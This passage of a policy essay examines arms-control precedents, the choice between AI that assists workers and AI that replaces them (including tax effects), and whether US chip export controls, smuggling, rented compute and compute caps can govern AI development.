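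The Chemical Weapons Convention is the largest case of states destroying a whole class of weapon that they had built and used. Giving up gas was easier because modern armies had come to doubt its military value. Soldiers with masks and suits can survive it, the wind can carry it off target, and explosives are usually more effective. Gas still works well against people without protection, as Iraq showed against Iranian troops and Kurdish villagers in the 1980s, and later violations of the convention also targeted unprotected people. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. International investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin again in 2017. Russia announced in 2017 that it had destroyed its whole declared stock. The next year, according to the British government, Russian agents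 used a nerve agent to poison a former spy in Salisbury.

The convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that none has ever taken place. Inspectors were good at confirming that governments had destroyed what they declared, but governments have been reluctant to use challenge inspections, which were designed to find what others had hidden.

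### Weapons nobody finished

Maas's list includes several weapons that states considered and dropped. He notes that it is hard to tell in hindsight whether the states held back or simply saw no use for the weapons, though three of his cases differ.

Edward Teller, the physicist who championed the hydrogen bomb, wanted to design a bomb of 10 gigatons, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Nobody built it, and the arithmetic is probably reason enough. The distance at which a blast flattens buildings grows with the cube root of the bomb's power, so the area grows as

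$$\text{area} \propto \text{yield}^{2/3}$$

The 10-gigaton bomb Teller proposed would have had a thousand times the power of a 10-megaton bomb but destroyed only about a hundred times the area. A thousand 10-megaton bombs would destroy about ten times as much area as Teller's bomb, and aircraft could carry them, so the American military gave up no advantage by turning it down.

"Death dust", radioactive material that an army would scatter to poison people or make land unusable, is a harder case to judge. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union investigated it and gave it up, even though an attempt to ban it by treaty failed. The dust endangered the soldiers handling it, and more intensely radioactive dust tended to decay sooner in storage. Nuclear and chemical weapons did similar jobs more reliably. Disgust may have contributed, but these practical problems seem enough to explain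 why all three countries gave it up.

The third case is a cruise missile driven by a nuclear reactor, which could fly enormous distances while leaving a trail of radioactive exhaust. American engineers ran the engine successfully on the ground, but the government cancelled the project in 1964, partly because officials worried about the risks of testing it in flight and partly because ballistic missiles could already do the same job. Russia later revived the idea because it doubted that its ballistic missiles would always get through American defences, and in October 2025 it announced a long test flight.

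These cases add little evidence that states will refuse a weapon they badly want. Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons and Sweden's decision to give up nuclear ones are better evidence, because those weapons could have worked.

### Autonomous weapons

States are now arguing about lethal autonomous weapons while the weapons' military value is still rising. Once someone activates such a weapon, it selects and attacks targets by itself. The person who launches it may not know exactly what it will hit, when or where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains. These weapons don't have to use AI, but AI makes them more capable and can make them harder to predict.

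UN member states began discussing these weapons in 2013, according to Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung's *Code and Conflict*. Most of the work has gone through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. The convention takes decisions by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. In October 2026, 163 states backed a General Assembly committee's call to negotiate rules. The convention held its review conference in Geneva the following month. According to KIOS's *Killer robots* (2026), Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda, and the United States proposed five years of talks on optional guidelines.

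The conference ended before dawn on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to start developing international rules over the next two years. Some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The agreement leaves open whether the rules will be binding. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but accepted that people could see the glass as half empty.

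After thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons, states have agreed only to draft a text. Even a strong treaty would probably not stop them from developing the technology. The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Those rules would change what form the weapons take and how they are used.

Members of the same convention acted faster in 1995, when they banned lasers designed to blind people permanently before any army had used them widely. But armies could keep the lasers they valued most, for aiming and measuring distance, so they gave up very little. Autonomy is far more useful to them, because a drone that picks its own target can keep operating when an enemy jams the radio link to its pilot. Countries developing these weapons are among the most reluctant to accept binding rules.

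### Which conditions carry over to AI

Verification has the best-documented record. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how inspectors enforce nuclear agreements. States declare all their nuclear material, inspectors measure it and monitor the plants, and intelligence agencies pass on tips about secret sites. The strongest systems have had no known major failures. Under earlier, weaker systems, inspectors concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq came close to a bomb before governments tightened the rules. Baker argues that governments could make verifying large-scale AI training about as manageable if they first develop ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets and set up a limited system that they can expand later.

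Detecting a violation doesn't force the violator to stop. American intelligence caught Russia developing a missile that the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned, but the treaty still ended in 2019 when the United States withdrew.

AI is also harder to inspect than nuclear weapons. AI chips give off no radiation for a border guard to detect, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, and the nuclear inspection system took decades to build. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that any trained expert can check, while nobody has a comparable way to show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. A treaty that permits safe models and forbids dangerous ones would need such a method, whereas a treaty that limits the amount of training would avoid part of this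 difficulty.

How good verification has to be depends on how tempting it is to cheat. Suppose a government gains $G$ if it cheats successfully and loses $L$ if the others catch it in time, and that they catch it with probability $p$. Cheating doesn't pay when

$$p > \frac{G}{G+L}$$

If a state would gain as much from cheating undetected as it would lose from being caught, inspectors need to catch more than half of all cheats to deter it. If the gain is nine times the loss, they need to catch more than nine in ten. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) expects the benefits of breaking an AI agreement to look very large, and assumes that states might spend billions of dollars to evade it. An AI treaty might therefore need better inspections than the Chemical Weapons Convention has, even though AI is harder to inspect than chemical weapons.

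Only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips, just as nuclear material had fairly few suppliers. This gives governments something to control, at least for a while. But a finished AI model is a file that a thief can copy, whereas a thief who wants a bomb has to steal plutonium. Private companies also lead AI and sell it around the world, while governments owned the early nuclear industry.

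Visible harm made several of these agreements easier. People had seen what gas did in the First World War and what the atomic bomb did to Hiroshima. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the accident risks of AI are subtler and can sound far-fetched, and that governments may have to decide before any comparable disaster demonstrates them. States did ban biological weapons and blinding lasers without such a disaster, but they were giving up less.

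Of the conditions that make states willing to give up a weapon, AI is furthest from meeting the one that falling behind does little harm. A country that can still destroy its attacker after a surprise attack gains little from having more bombs, so nuclear powers could agree on limits without feeling much weaker. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being worth having. Falling behind may matter less for most countries, because they can rent access to American or Chinese models, much as Japan relies on American nuclear weapons, but the United States and China could rent only from each other.

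## Whether AI must replace workers or can be built to assist them

Most of what companies build with AI is for ordinary work, and the clearest dispute about what form it takes is whether it will do people's jobs or help people do them. Barnett and colleagues call this a false choice. They expect AI to assist workers in the short run, while its abilities are limited. In the long run, they think systems that replace workers will be so much more competitive that someone is bound to build them.

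### The cleaner and the robots

Barnett and colleagues use the example of cleaning a room. One could give a cleaner better tools, such as a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm that picks up rubbish, or build a robot that cleans the room by itself. However good the tools are, a cleaner can only be in one room at a time, while a factory could make a thousand robots that each clean a different room at once, with no cleaners. Barnett and colleagues think this reasoning applies to virtually every job.

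Human time does limit what an assisted worker can do, but in a job like cleaning rooms, that limit only matters once a robot can do the work well enough and costs less than a cleaner. The result of cleaning a room also stays the same, while much of economic growth comes from doing new things. In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson (2022) imagines engineers who automated every job in ancient Greece, from herding sheep to repairing carts. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure but nothing like modern health or living standards, because the value of goods such as clay pots is limited. He concludes that helping people do new things is worth more than automating what they already do.

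This shows that automating a fixed list of jobs is less valuable than it sounds, but not that people will get the new jobs. The imaginary Greek machines could only do the work Greeks did, whereas Barnett and colleagues expect AI that can learn any job, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, base their argument more on reliability. They argue that a tool that works alone must be nearly flawless, but a stethoscope can be useful to a doctor without being anywhere near perfect. They also point out that a tool can assist a worker and still make the worker's skills less valuable. One tool they imagine for aircraft maintenance guides "any kid with a screwdriver" through each step. Another helps a trained mechanic diagnose difficult faults, and only this one makes the mechanic's training more valuable.

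### The Turing Trap

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing machines by whether they could pass for a human in conversation. Brynjolfsson thinks the goal of imitating people has had too much influence on AI. If machines can do what workers do, workers lose bargaining power, and wealth moves to whoever owns the machines. Political power tends to follow wealth, so workers may then be unable to change the arrangement. He calls this the Turing Trap.

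In an article that Drago quotes, Barnett guessed that there was a two-in-three chance of wages falling below what a person needs to survive within a hundred years. The Mechanize founders expect taxes, investments and charity to spread the wealth anyway, and they note that rich countries already redistribute a great deal. Brynjolfsson worries that people whose work nobody needs would have little power to demand redistribution.

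He argues that the incentives already favour automation too much. Researchers like to copy human abilities because they know the task is possible. Managers find it easier to swap a machine into an existing process than to redesign the process. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson add that a firm can gain from automation that makes it less productive. Suppose a firm produces $100 of value and pays $40 of it to skilled workers who would be hard to replace. If a machine that costs $15 takes over their work but reduces output to $90, the owners' share rises from $60 to $75. Cyrus McCormick's moulding machines, which made worse castings but broke a union, fit this pattern.

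Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson also blame the AI field's ambition to build machines that exceed all human abilities. They doubt the field is close to succeeding, and their case depends a good deal on that doubt, because a company that expects AI to do a whole job in three years has little reason to spend two years building a tool for the person who does it now.

### Taxes on workers and machines

Tax is the easiest of these incentives to measure. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated that American taxes took 25.5 per cent of what employers spent on labour, or 33.5 per cent if benefits that people lose when they find work are included. The tax on the return from software and equipment was about 20 per cent in 2000, 10 per cent in the 2010s and 5 per cent after the 2017 tax reform. About half of the fall between 2000 and the 2010s came from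 rules that let firms deduct the cost of a machine sooner.

In their model, the best tax rates would be 18.22 per cent on labour and 26.65 per cent on capital. Moving to these from the rates of the 2010s would raise employment by about 4 per cent and reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1 per cent. If the government couldn't change the tax rates on labour and capital, it could tax automation at 10.15 per cent, so that firms would automate a task only if this cut its cost by more than that percentage. This tax would raise employment by 1.14 per cent.

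The exact rates are open to dispute. The more people cut their saving and investment in response to a tax on capital, the less attractive a high rate becomes. The economist Eric Zwick, commenting on the paper, cited estimates of that response at least nine times as large as the one in the model. He accepted, though, that the tax burden on capital had fallen, and he considered the general direction of the results more reliable than the numbers. Lawrence Katz, another commentator, doubted that tax officials could tell software that replaces workers from software that helps them. ITIF (2020), an American technology think tank, rejected the whole of a related MIT report, including its comparison of the two taxes.

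### How far a tax can go

Suppose a bookkeeper with an AI assistant takes an hour to prepare a client's accounts, and won't do it for less than $20 after tax. With a labour tax of 25.5 per cent, the employer has to spend $26.85, because the bookkeeper keeps 74.5 per cent of that. The assistant costs another $1. The table compares this with an AI system that does the whole job.

| | Labour taxed at 25.5% | Labour taxed at 18.22% | Labour untaxed |
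|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper plus assistant | $27.85 | $25.46 | $21.00 |
| Cheaper option if automation costs $26 | Automation | Bookkeeper | Bookkeeper |
| Cheaper option if automation costs $22 | Automation | Automation | Bookkeeper |
| Cheaper option if automation costs $15 | Automation | Automation | Automation |

At $26, whether the bookkeeper keeps the work depends on the tax. At $15, the bookkeeper would lose the work even if the labour tax were abolished, unless the government subsidised the bookkeeper or restricted the machine.

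Raising the tax on capital makes software only slightly more expensive to use, because the tax falls on the investor's return and not on the full price of the software. Business software loses about 23 per cent of its value each year. If investors want a return of about 4.3 per cent after tax, raising the rate from 10 to 26.65 per cent makes the software about 4 per cent more expensive to use. The price of automation would rise from $26 to about $27, still less than the bookkeeper's $27.85. The automation tax of 10.15 per cent would raise it to $28.64 and save the bookkeeper's job, but only until the price before tax fell to about $25.

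How long a tax cut protects the job therefore depends on how quickly automation gets cheaper. The cut from 25.5 to 18.22 per cent keeps the bookkeeper competitive until the price of automation falls from $27.85 to $25.46. That protection lasts about 21 months if the price falls by 5 per cent a year, and about seven weeks if it halves every year.

The assistant could improve too. If it let the bookkeeper finish in half an hour, the job would cost $14.42 even at the higher tax, less than the $15 for automation. One bookkeeper would then do the work of two, so both would keep their jobs only if clients wanted twice as much bookkeeping. Demand for air travel grew in a similar way. According to Brynjolfsson, jet engines let each pilot carry passengers much further in an hour, but people flew so much more that the number of pilots grew.

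But if automation keeps getting cheaper, the assistant has to keep cutting the time the bookkeeper spends on each job, until hardly any human work is left. This is the best reason to think Barnett and colleagues are right about the long run, at least for jobs where customers care only about the result.

### Workers as customers

Drago expects an enormous market for tools that help people compete with automation, because people will pay to stay employed. But he warns that this market is strongest while ordinary people still earn enough to be important customers. He wants developers to build the tools now, because they might never become competitive if too many people lose their wages first.

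Drago also expects these tools to improve faster, because individual workers outnumber large companies and give developers quicker feedback. That could cut costs, as growing sales did for solar panels. His own company builds AI for individuals, and he admits that many customers won't necessarily have much money to spend and that he can't guarantee the plan will work. Another difficulty is that employers usually choose the tools people use at work. Even if a bookkeeper buys a better assistant, her employer can still buy the automated system.

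### How people use AI now

Anthropic sorts conversations with its Claude models into automated use, where a person hands over a task with little further input, and augmented use, where the person and the model work on it together. Anthropic (2026) reported in January that 52 per cent of conversations on its chat service in November 2025 were augmented and 45 per cent were automated. Automated use had been more common in the previous report. The augmented share was 53 per cent in February 2026, according to PPC Land.

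These shares understate automation, because a single instruction to an AI agent can start hours of work. In June, Anthropic (2026) compared its chat and office products with Claude Code, an agent that people use mostly for programming. When the output was a blog post or article, the median chat or office conversation took 13 rounds of messages, while the median Claude Code session took a single human prompt. People left more decisions to Claude in Claude Code even when both products used the same model. This suggests that a product's design affects whether people delegate or collaborate, although people who already want to delegate probably choose Claude Code.

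Anthropic's own staff face the limit on human time that the room-cleaning example describes. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the agents that employees directed worked six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. The agents spent about 80 per cent of their session time waiting for a person, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* Such a company can save a lot of time by needing fewer human decisions. Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work* reports that the share of Anthropic's AI research and development that Claude led, under supervision, rose from less than 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August.

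Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) is based on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, which Anthropic makes. According to Under30CEO's *AI Adoption Is Driving Output, Not Layoffs, Anthropic Study Finds*, only two of the companies said AI had eliminated a role and cost someone a job, but about two-thirds had hired fewer people than they otherwise would have. The most valuable uses often involved reorganising people's roles, as Brynjolfsson would expect. But of 100 internal tools that the interviewees had built with AI and described in detail, 80 automated something people used to do by hand.

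### What AI can do alone

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests replacement more directly. AI agents attempt freelance projects that clients had paid for, and the score is the share of projects in which their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5 per cent. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026).

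An agent that fails on most projects can still replace people if someone can check its work cheaply. Suppose a client lets the agent try first and hires a freelancer only when it fails. This saves money on average if the attempt and the check together cost less than the freelancer's fee multiplied by the agent's success rate. For a $1,000 project, that limit is $25 if the agent succeeds 2.5 per cent of the time, and $400 if it succeeds 40 per cent of the time. The argument that automation must be nearly flawless is therefore weak for work that a client can inspect and reject, but much stronger for work such as surgery, where the patient can't reject a bad result.

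None of this shows that developers had to build AI this way. The evidence so far fits Barnett and colleagues' prediction that AI would first assist workers and later replace them, but it would also fit if AI companies had become good at automation because they spent most of their money on it. Nobody has put comparable sums into tools that make workers more valuable, just as record-playback never received the support that numerical control did.

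### Pace or final outcome

A policy changes only the pace of automation if, like the tax cut for the bookkeeper, its effect disappears once automation is cheap enough. Better evidence would come from comparing two similar countries that could buy the same AI at the same prices, where only one supported tools that assist workers for ten years and then stopped. If people in both countries later did about the same share of the work, the policy would have only delayed automation. If employers in the first country kept choosing assisted workers without any support, the policy would have changed the outcome.

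Health care and education would be good places to try building AI that assists workers, because government pays for much of both. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson note that government insurance pays for 43 per cent of American health spending, and that public money covers 92 per cent of spending on schools. Governments can also change what hospitals buy. A 2009 law used payments and penalties to get hospitals to keep electronic records, and the share that did so rose from about 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent in less than a decade. But electronic records weren't competing with a cheaper alternative that improved every year, so this example doesn't show that hospitals would keep paying for assisted staff if automation cost far less.

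A permanent rule, such as one requiring a doctor to make every diagnosis, could also change the outcome. But it would have to last for decades after AI alone became cheaper and at least as accurate. It would be more likely to last in services that people need locally. Katz cited a French study in which automation raised employment in industries that faced foreign competition, so restricting automation in those industries could send the work abroad.

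Delay could matter even if full automation eventually comes. Workers who still have bargaining power could use the extra years to settle who owns the machines and how governments tax the profits. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Misuse Dossier And 2030 Economic Model* (2026) describes an extreme scenario by economists working with Anthropic, in which AI automates about half of all cognitive work by 2030 and labour's share of American income falls from 60 to 45.2 per cent. Preventing the worst effects would take transfers worth roughly 9 per cent of GDP, about what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare together. Workers would find it easier to win a programme of that size while employers still needed them.

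## Whether the inputs to AI can be controlled

Taxes and hospital budgets influence how people use AI that already exists. To influence who can build it, a government has to control something developers need, and Barnett and colleagues doubt that this works for long. Their historical examples include Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery and the American restrictions on exporting encryption in the 1990s. Both controls failed, but what got out of the country was different in each case.

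British laws dating from the eighteenth century banned the export of textile machines and forbade skilled workers to emigrate. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had apprenticed in a Derbyshire cotton mill, sailed to the United States anyway. By the end of 1790 he had rebuilt the spinning machinery in Rhode Island, largely from memory, about twenty years after Richard Arkwright opened his first water-powered mill in England. Parliament let workers emigrate freely from 1824 and dropped the machinery ban in 1843.

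Slater's knowledge was enough because ordinary craftsmen could make the parts. The laws may have added some years to the delay, though their effect is hard to separate from how slowly industries usually spread.

Encryption software leaked much faster. The American government treated strong encryption software as a munition, so anyone exporting it needed a licence. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon turned up abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years and brought no charges. While the case was open, MIT Press printed the program's code as a book, which people overseas could scan. By 2000 the government had lifted most of the limits. For several years, though, American companies had sold foreign customers web browsers with deliberately weak encryption, so even these failed controls delayed strong protection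 for many ordinary users.

Some inputs to AI are harder to control than others. A researcher can memorize a training method and take it to another company, as Slater did with textile machinery, and a finished model is a file that people can copy, like PGP. But nobody can reproduce an advanced chip from memory with the help of local craftsmen, and the file is useless without chips to run it.

### Why governments look at chips

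Proposals for governing AI concentrate on compute mainly because it is easier to control than the other inputs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that compute is much easier to withhold from someone than data, algorithms or trained models. Large data centres are hard to hide, officials can measure how much computing power a developer has, and the chips come from very few suppliers.

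Nvidia designs most AI chips. To print the circuits, a factory needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light of a very short wavelength to draw very fine patterns on silicon. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these machines. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Each processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data quickly. Two South Korean firms and one American firm make nearly all of this memory. Other companies assemble the chips into servers, which mostly go to the data centres of a few large buyers. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

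That last figure comes from *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of Epoch AI's estimates. Since 2022, 72 per cent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. People often quote older figures of 75 and 15 per cent. Epoch AI reported those as shares of the performance of AI chip clusters in May 2025, so comparing them with the newer figures doesn't show that China's share has fallen.

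Analysts usually measure compute in units of Nvidia's H100, a chip that first shipped in 2022. The largest known AI data centre, in Tennessee, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent as much.

### Four years of chip controls

The American controls on chip exports to China are the best test of whether restricting the inputs to AI can work. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, restricted exports of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia quickly designed the H800, a slightly weaker chip for China that fell just under the limit. Swanson and Tobin write in *Did US tech control failure spur China's AI leap?* that officials took about a year to ban the H800, and that Chinese companies stockpiled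 it in the meantime.

The Chinese company DeepSeek said it used Nvidia H800 chips to train the model that alarmed American investors in January 2025. It could have bought those chips legally, and by 2021 it already owned at least 10,000 of an earlier Nvidia chip. DeepSeek's success is therefore better evidence that officials wrote the first rule badly than that chips don't matter.

The government tightened the rules in October 2023 and extended them to high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere and restricted the export of some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*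 recounts. It had already restricted the H20, another chip Nvidia had designed for China. It relented in July, and China then began limiting H20 imports.

In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a better chip. The rule that followed in January requires officials to review each application and limits shipments of a product to China to half of what American customers receive (Federal Register). IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule could permit shipments of up to a million chips.

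A policy that has changed direction this often is a poor guide to what steady controls would achieve.

### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Smugglers have also brought many chips into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total at about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two estimates, one based on known cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and the other on the number of dealers in China and how much each sells. The range is wide mostly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

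In the largest prosecution for smuggling AI servers to China, American prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro in March 2026. According to AP's *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026), the indictment describes a company in Southeast Asia that ordered $2.5 billion worth of servers, at least $510 million of which went on to China. Investigators say the defendants set up fake equipment to pass audits. Trade records also look suspicious, because China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

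If Epoch AI's central estimate is right, smuggled chips make up about a third of China's compute, which means smuggling has increased the total by half. That is a large leak, but smuggled chips can't be copied as some earlier technologies were. Americans could copy Slater's spinning mill once he had built one, and a single copy of PGP could become a million, whereas smugglers have to bring in every chip separately and start again when a better one comes out.

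Renting chips was easier than smuggling them, and it looked legal. The Bureau had earlier advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the provider ships nothing to the user (WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, partly because data centres there served Chinese customers.

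A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this route. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to supply chips to a foreign data centre if they know it gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, more computing power than about 758 H100s. Exporters have to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns those customers. If the data centre's operator won't tell them, the law presumes that they knew. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to those four Asian countries and Brazil. It does not appear to cover data centres inside the United States.

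The threshold of 750 H100 chips is low enough to constrain the largest training runs. These now probably exceed 10²⁶ operations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If an H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 750 of them would need more than ten years to complete a run of that size.

### How long the delay is

The Chinese developer Moonshot rents computing power and prefers foreign providers, so the new rule affects it more than most. A person with knowledge of its operations told Reuters that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas access. Its next flagship model might not arrive until the middle of 2027. According to the Reuters report, published in The Business Times as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, the rule could also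 push GLM-5.5, the flagship model of its rival Z.AI, into 2027, although that model was already late for other reasons.

These are forecasts from unnamed people, made within days of the rule taking effect. Moonshot is also looking for computing power in Europe. Existing providers have until 17 February 2027 to get licences, which officials will consider case by case.

If the forecast is right, the effect depends on whether later gaps are also longer. If Moonshot missed one deadline and then returned to a release every six months, it would stay six months behind where it would have been. But if every gap were twice as long and each new model improved on the last by as much as before, Moonshot would fall another six months behind every year.

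So far the lag seems to be months. In September, Mozilla estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were three to six months behind the frontier. Many of these models are Chinese. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* suggests that the lag could grow to nine months. Even nine months is less than the one- or two-year lead Amodei hoped export controls would provide, and nobody can say how much of the lag the controls caused.

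Comparing the best models also misses part of the effect, because a company needs chips to serve its customers as well as to train models. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2, released in July 2025, scored very well on tests but ran so slowly that the company publicly acknowledged the complaints.

The controls have only delayed AI development, and only in one country. The United States has not tried to slow development at home, and the total computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. So the controls show that a country with influence over the suppliers can slow a determined rival, at least for a few years, but they don't show whether governments could prevent an AI system that all of them agreed was too dangerous.

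### Whether the controls helped Huawei

A common objection to chip controls is that a country that can't buy chips will learn to make them. Zhipu (also called Z.AI) and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, and Moonshot reportedly plans to approach Chinese chipmakers too. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and should make about 1.5 million in 2026.

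The chips are weak, though. Huawei's newest has roughly half the performance of the four-year-old H100, and its total output for 2026 has less than 4 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's. Much of that output depends on foreign parts that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* makes a similar forecast and argues for keeping the controls.

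The two kinds of export control have opposite effects on Huawei. Banning the sale of Nvidia's chips to China gives Huawei customers it would otherwise have struggled to win, much as German subsidies gave solar manufacturers a market. Banning the sale of lithography machines and memory stops Huawei from making enough good chips to serve those customers. China already wanted independence before the main controls, since it had set up a national fund for its chip industry eight years earlier, in 2014.

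The controls have probably made Chinese developers more willing to use domestic chips, though there are not yet enough of them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA in *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that he expects the gap between Chinese and leading American models to widen in the near term, but that Chinese AI may become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. If so, the controls are delaying Chinese AI now but will lose Washington some influence later, because a company that has moved to Huawei's chips has little to fear from a ban on Nvidia's.

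### How better algorithms erode a cap

Some proposals for slowing AI would cap the compute that any developer may use in one training run. 80,000 Hours (2026) compares this to limiting a car's fuel, which works until engineers build a more efficient engine. If training efficiency improves by a factor of $g$ each year, a model that needs $k$ times the cap today will fit under it after

$$t = \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}$$

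years. At a threefold improvement each year, a model that needs ten times the cap fits under it in about 2.1 years.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Model that needs 10 times the cap | Model that needs 1,000 times the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| 3× | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| 10× | 1 year | 3 years |
| 50× | 7 months | 1.8 years |

Nobody knows which row is right. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) offers a guess that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. It calls the evidence shoddy. Developers rarely publish how much compute they used, and some estimates rest on a handful of models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* has a higher figure in its title, and *The Closing Window* (August 2026) gives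 the range of published estimates as 3 to 60.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score drops by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. This is the cost of running a finished model, and it falls partly because chips improve and sellers compete, so a regulator can't infer from it how much computing a developer needs for training.

To keep a particular capability out of reach, governments would have to keep lowering the cap. Training a model that needs 10²⁶ operations takes about 8,000 H100s running for a year. If efficiency triples annually, about 100 chips could train an equally capable model in a year after four years of gains, and a single chip could do it in little more than a year after eight. Inspectors can find 8,000 chips in a data centre, but they can't search every office for one. If efficiency instead rises tenfold each year, a single chip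 would be enough after about four years.

A cap may last longer than this arithmetic suggests, because some of the measured gains come from methods that work best in very large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested a decade of improvements at small scale and found a combined gain of about 8-fold, while an earlier estimate for the whole period was 22,000-fold. At the scale of 2023's models, it attributes most of the gain to the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If that is right, a cap that kept training runs small would also deny developers much of the benefit of new methods. However, the finding extrapolates from small experiments to runs about 100,000 times larger, so it may not hold.

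Researchers also need compute to test ideas for better algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) points out that restricting compute may therefore slow the algorithmic progress that undermines the restriction. A cap on single training runs would slow this progress less than a limit on a company's total supply of chips, since a company could still run thousands of small experiments under the cap.

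A cap on compute also does more to delay new frontier models than to keep existing capabilities away from terrorists. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that progress at the frontier has come mainly from more compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period studied, while improvements that all developers shared added a factor of 7.5. Below the frontier, the compute needed to reach modest levels of ability fell by a factor of up to 8,000.

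### Open weights and copied models

A follower often doesn't need to train a model. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, change them and run them, and the company can't take them back. Chinese developers have released many of their best models this way, partly because they are short of chips. If Moonshot doesn't have enough chips to serve its foreign users, companies with plenty of Nvidia chips can run its models for them.

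Weights leak as easily as PGP did, but they are harder to use. PGP ran on a home computer, while GLM-5.5, the delayed Z.AI model, is designed to have about 3 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network. Just holding them at one byte each would fill the memory of 38 H100s. Many companies could afford that, and smaller models need far less, so chip controls wouldn't keep an open model from a moderately rich group. They would limit how many copies the group could run, which matters if the danger comes from thousands of AI agents working at once. The new American rules don't restrict weights directly, because the November rule formally removed the control on them along with the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule.

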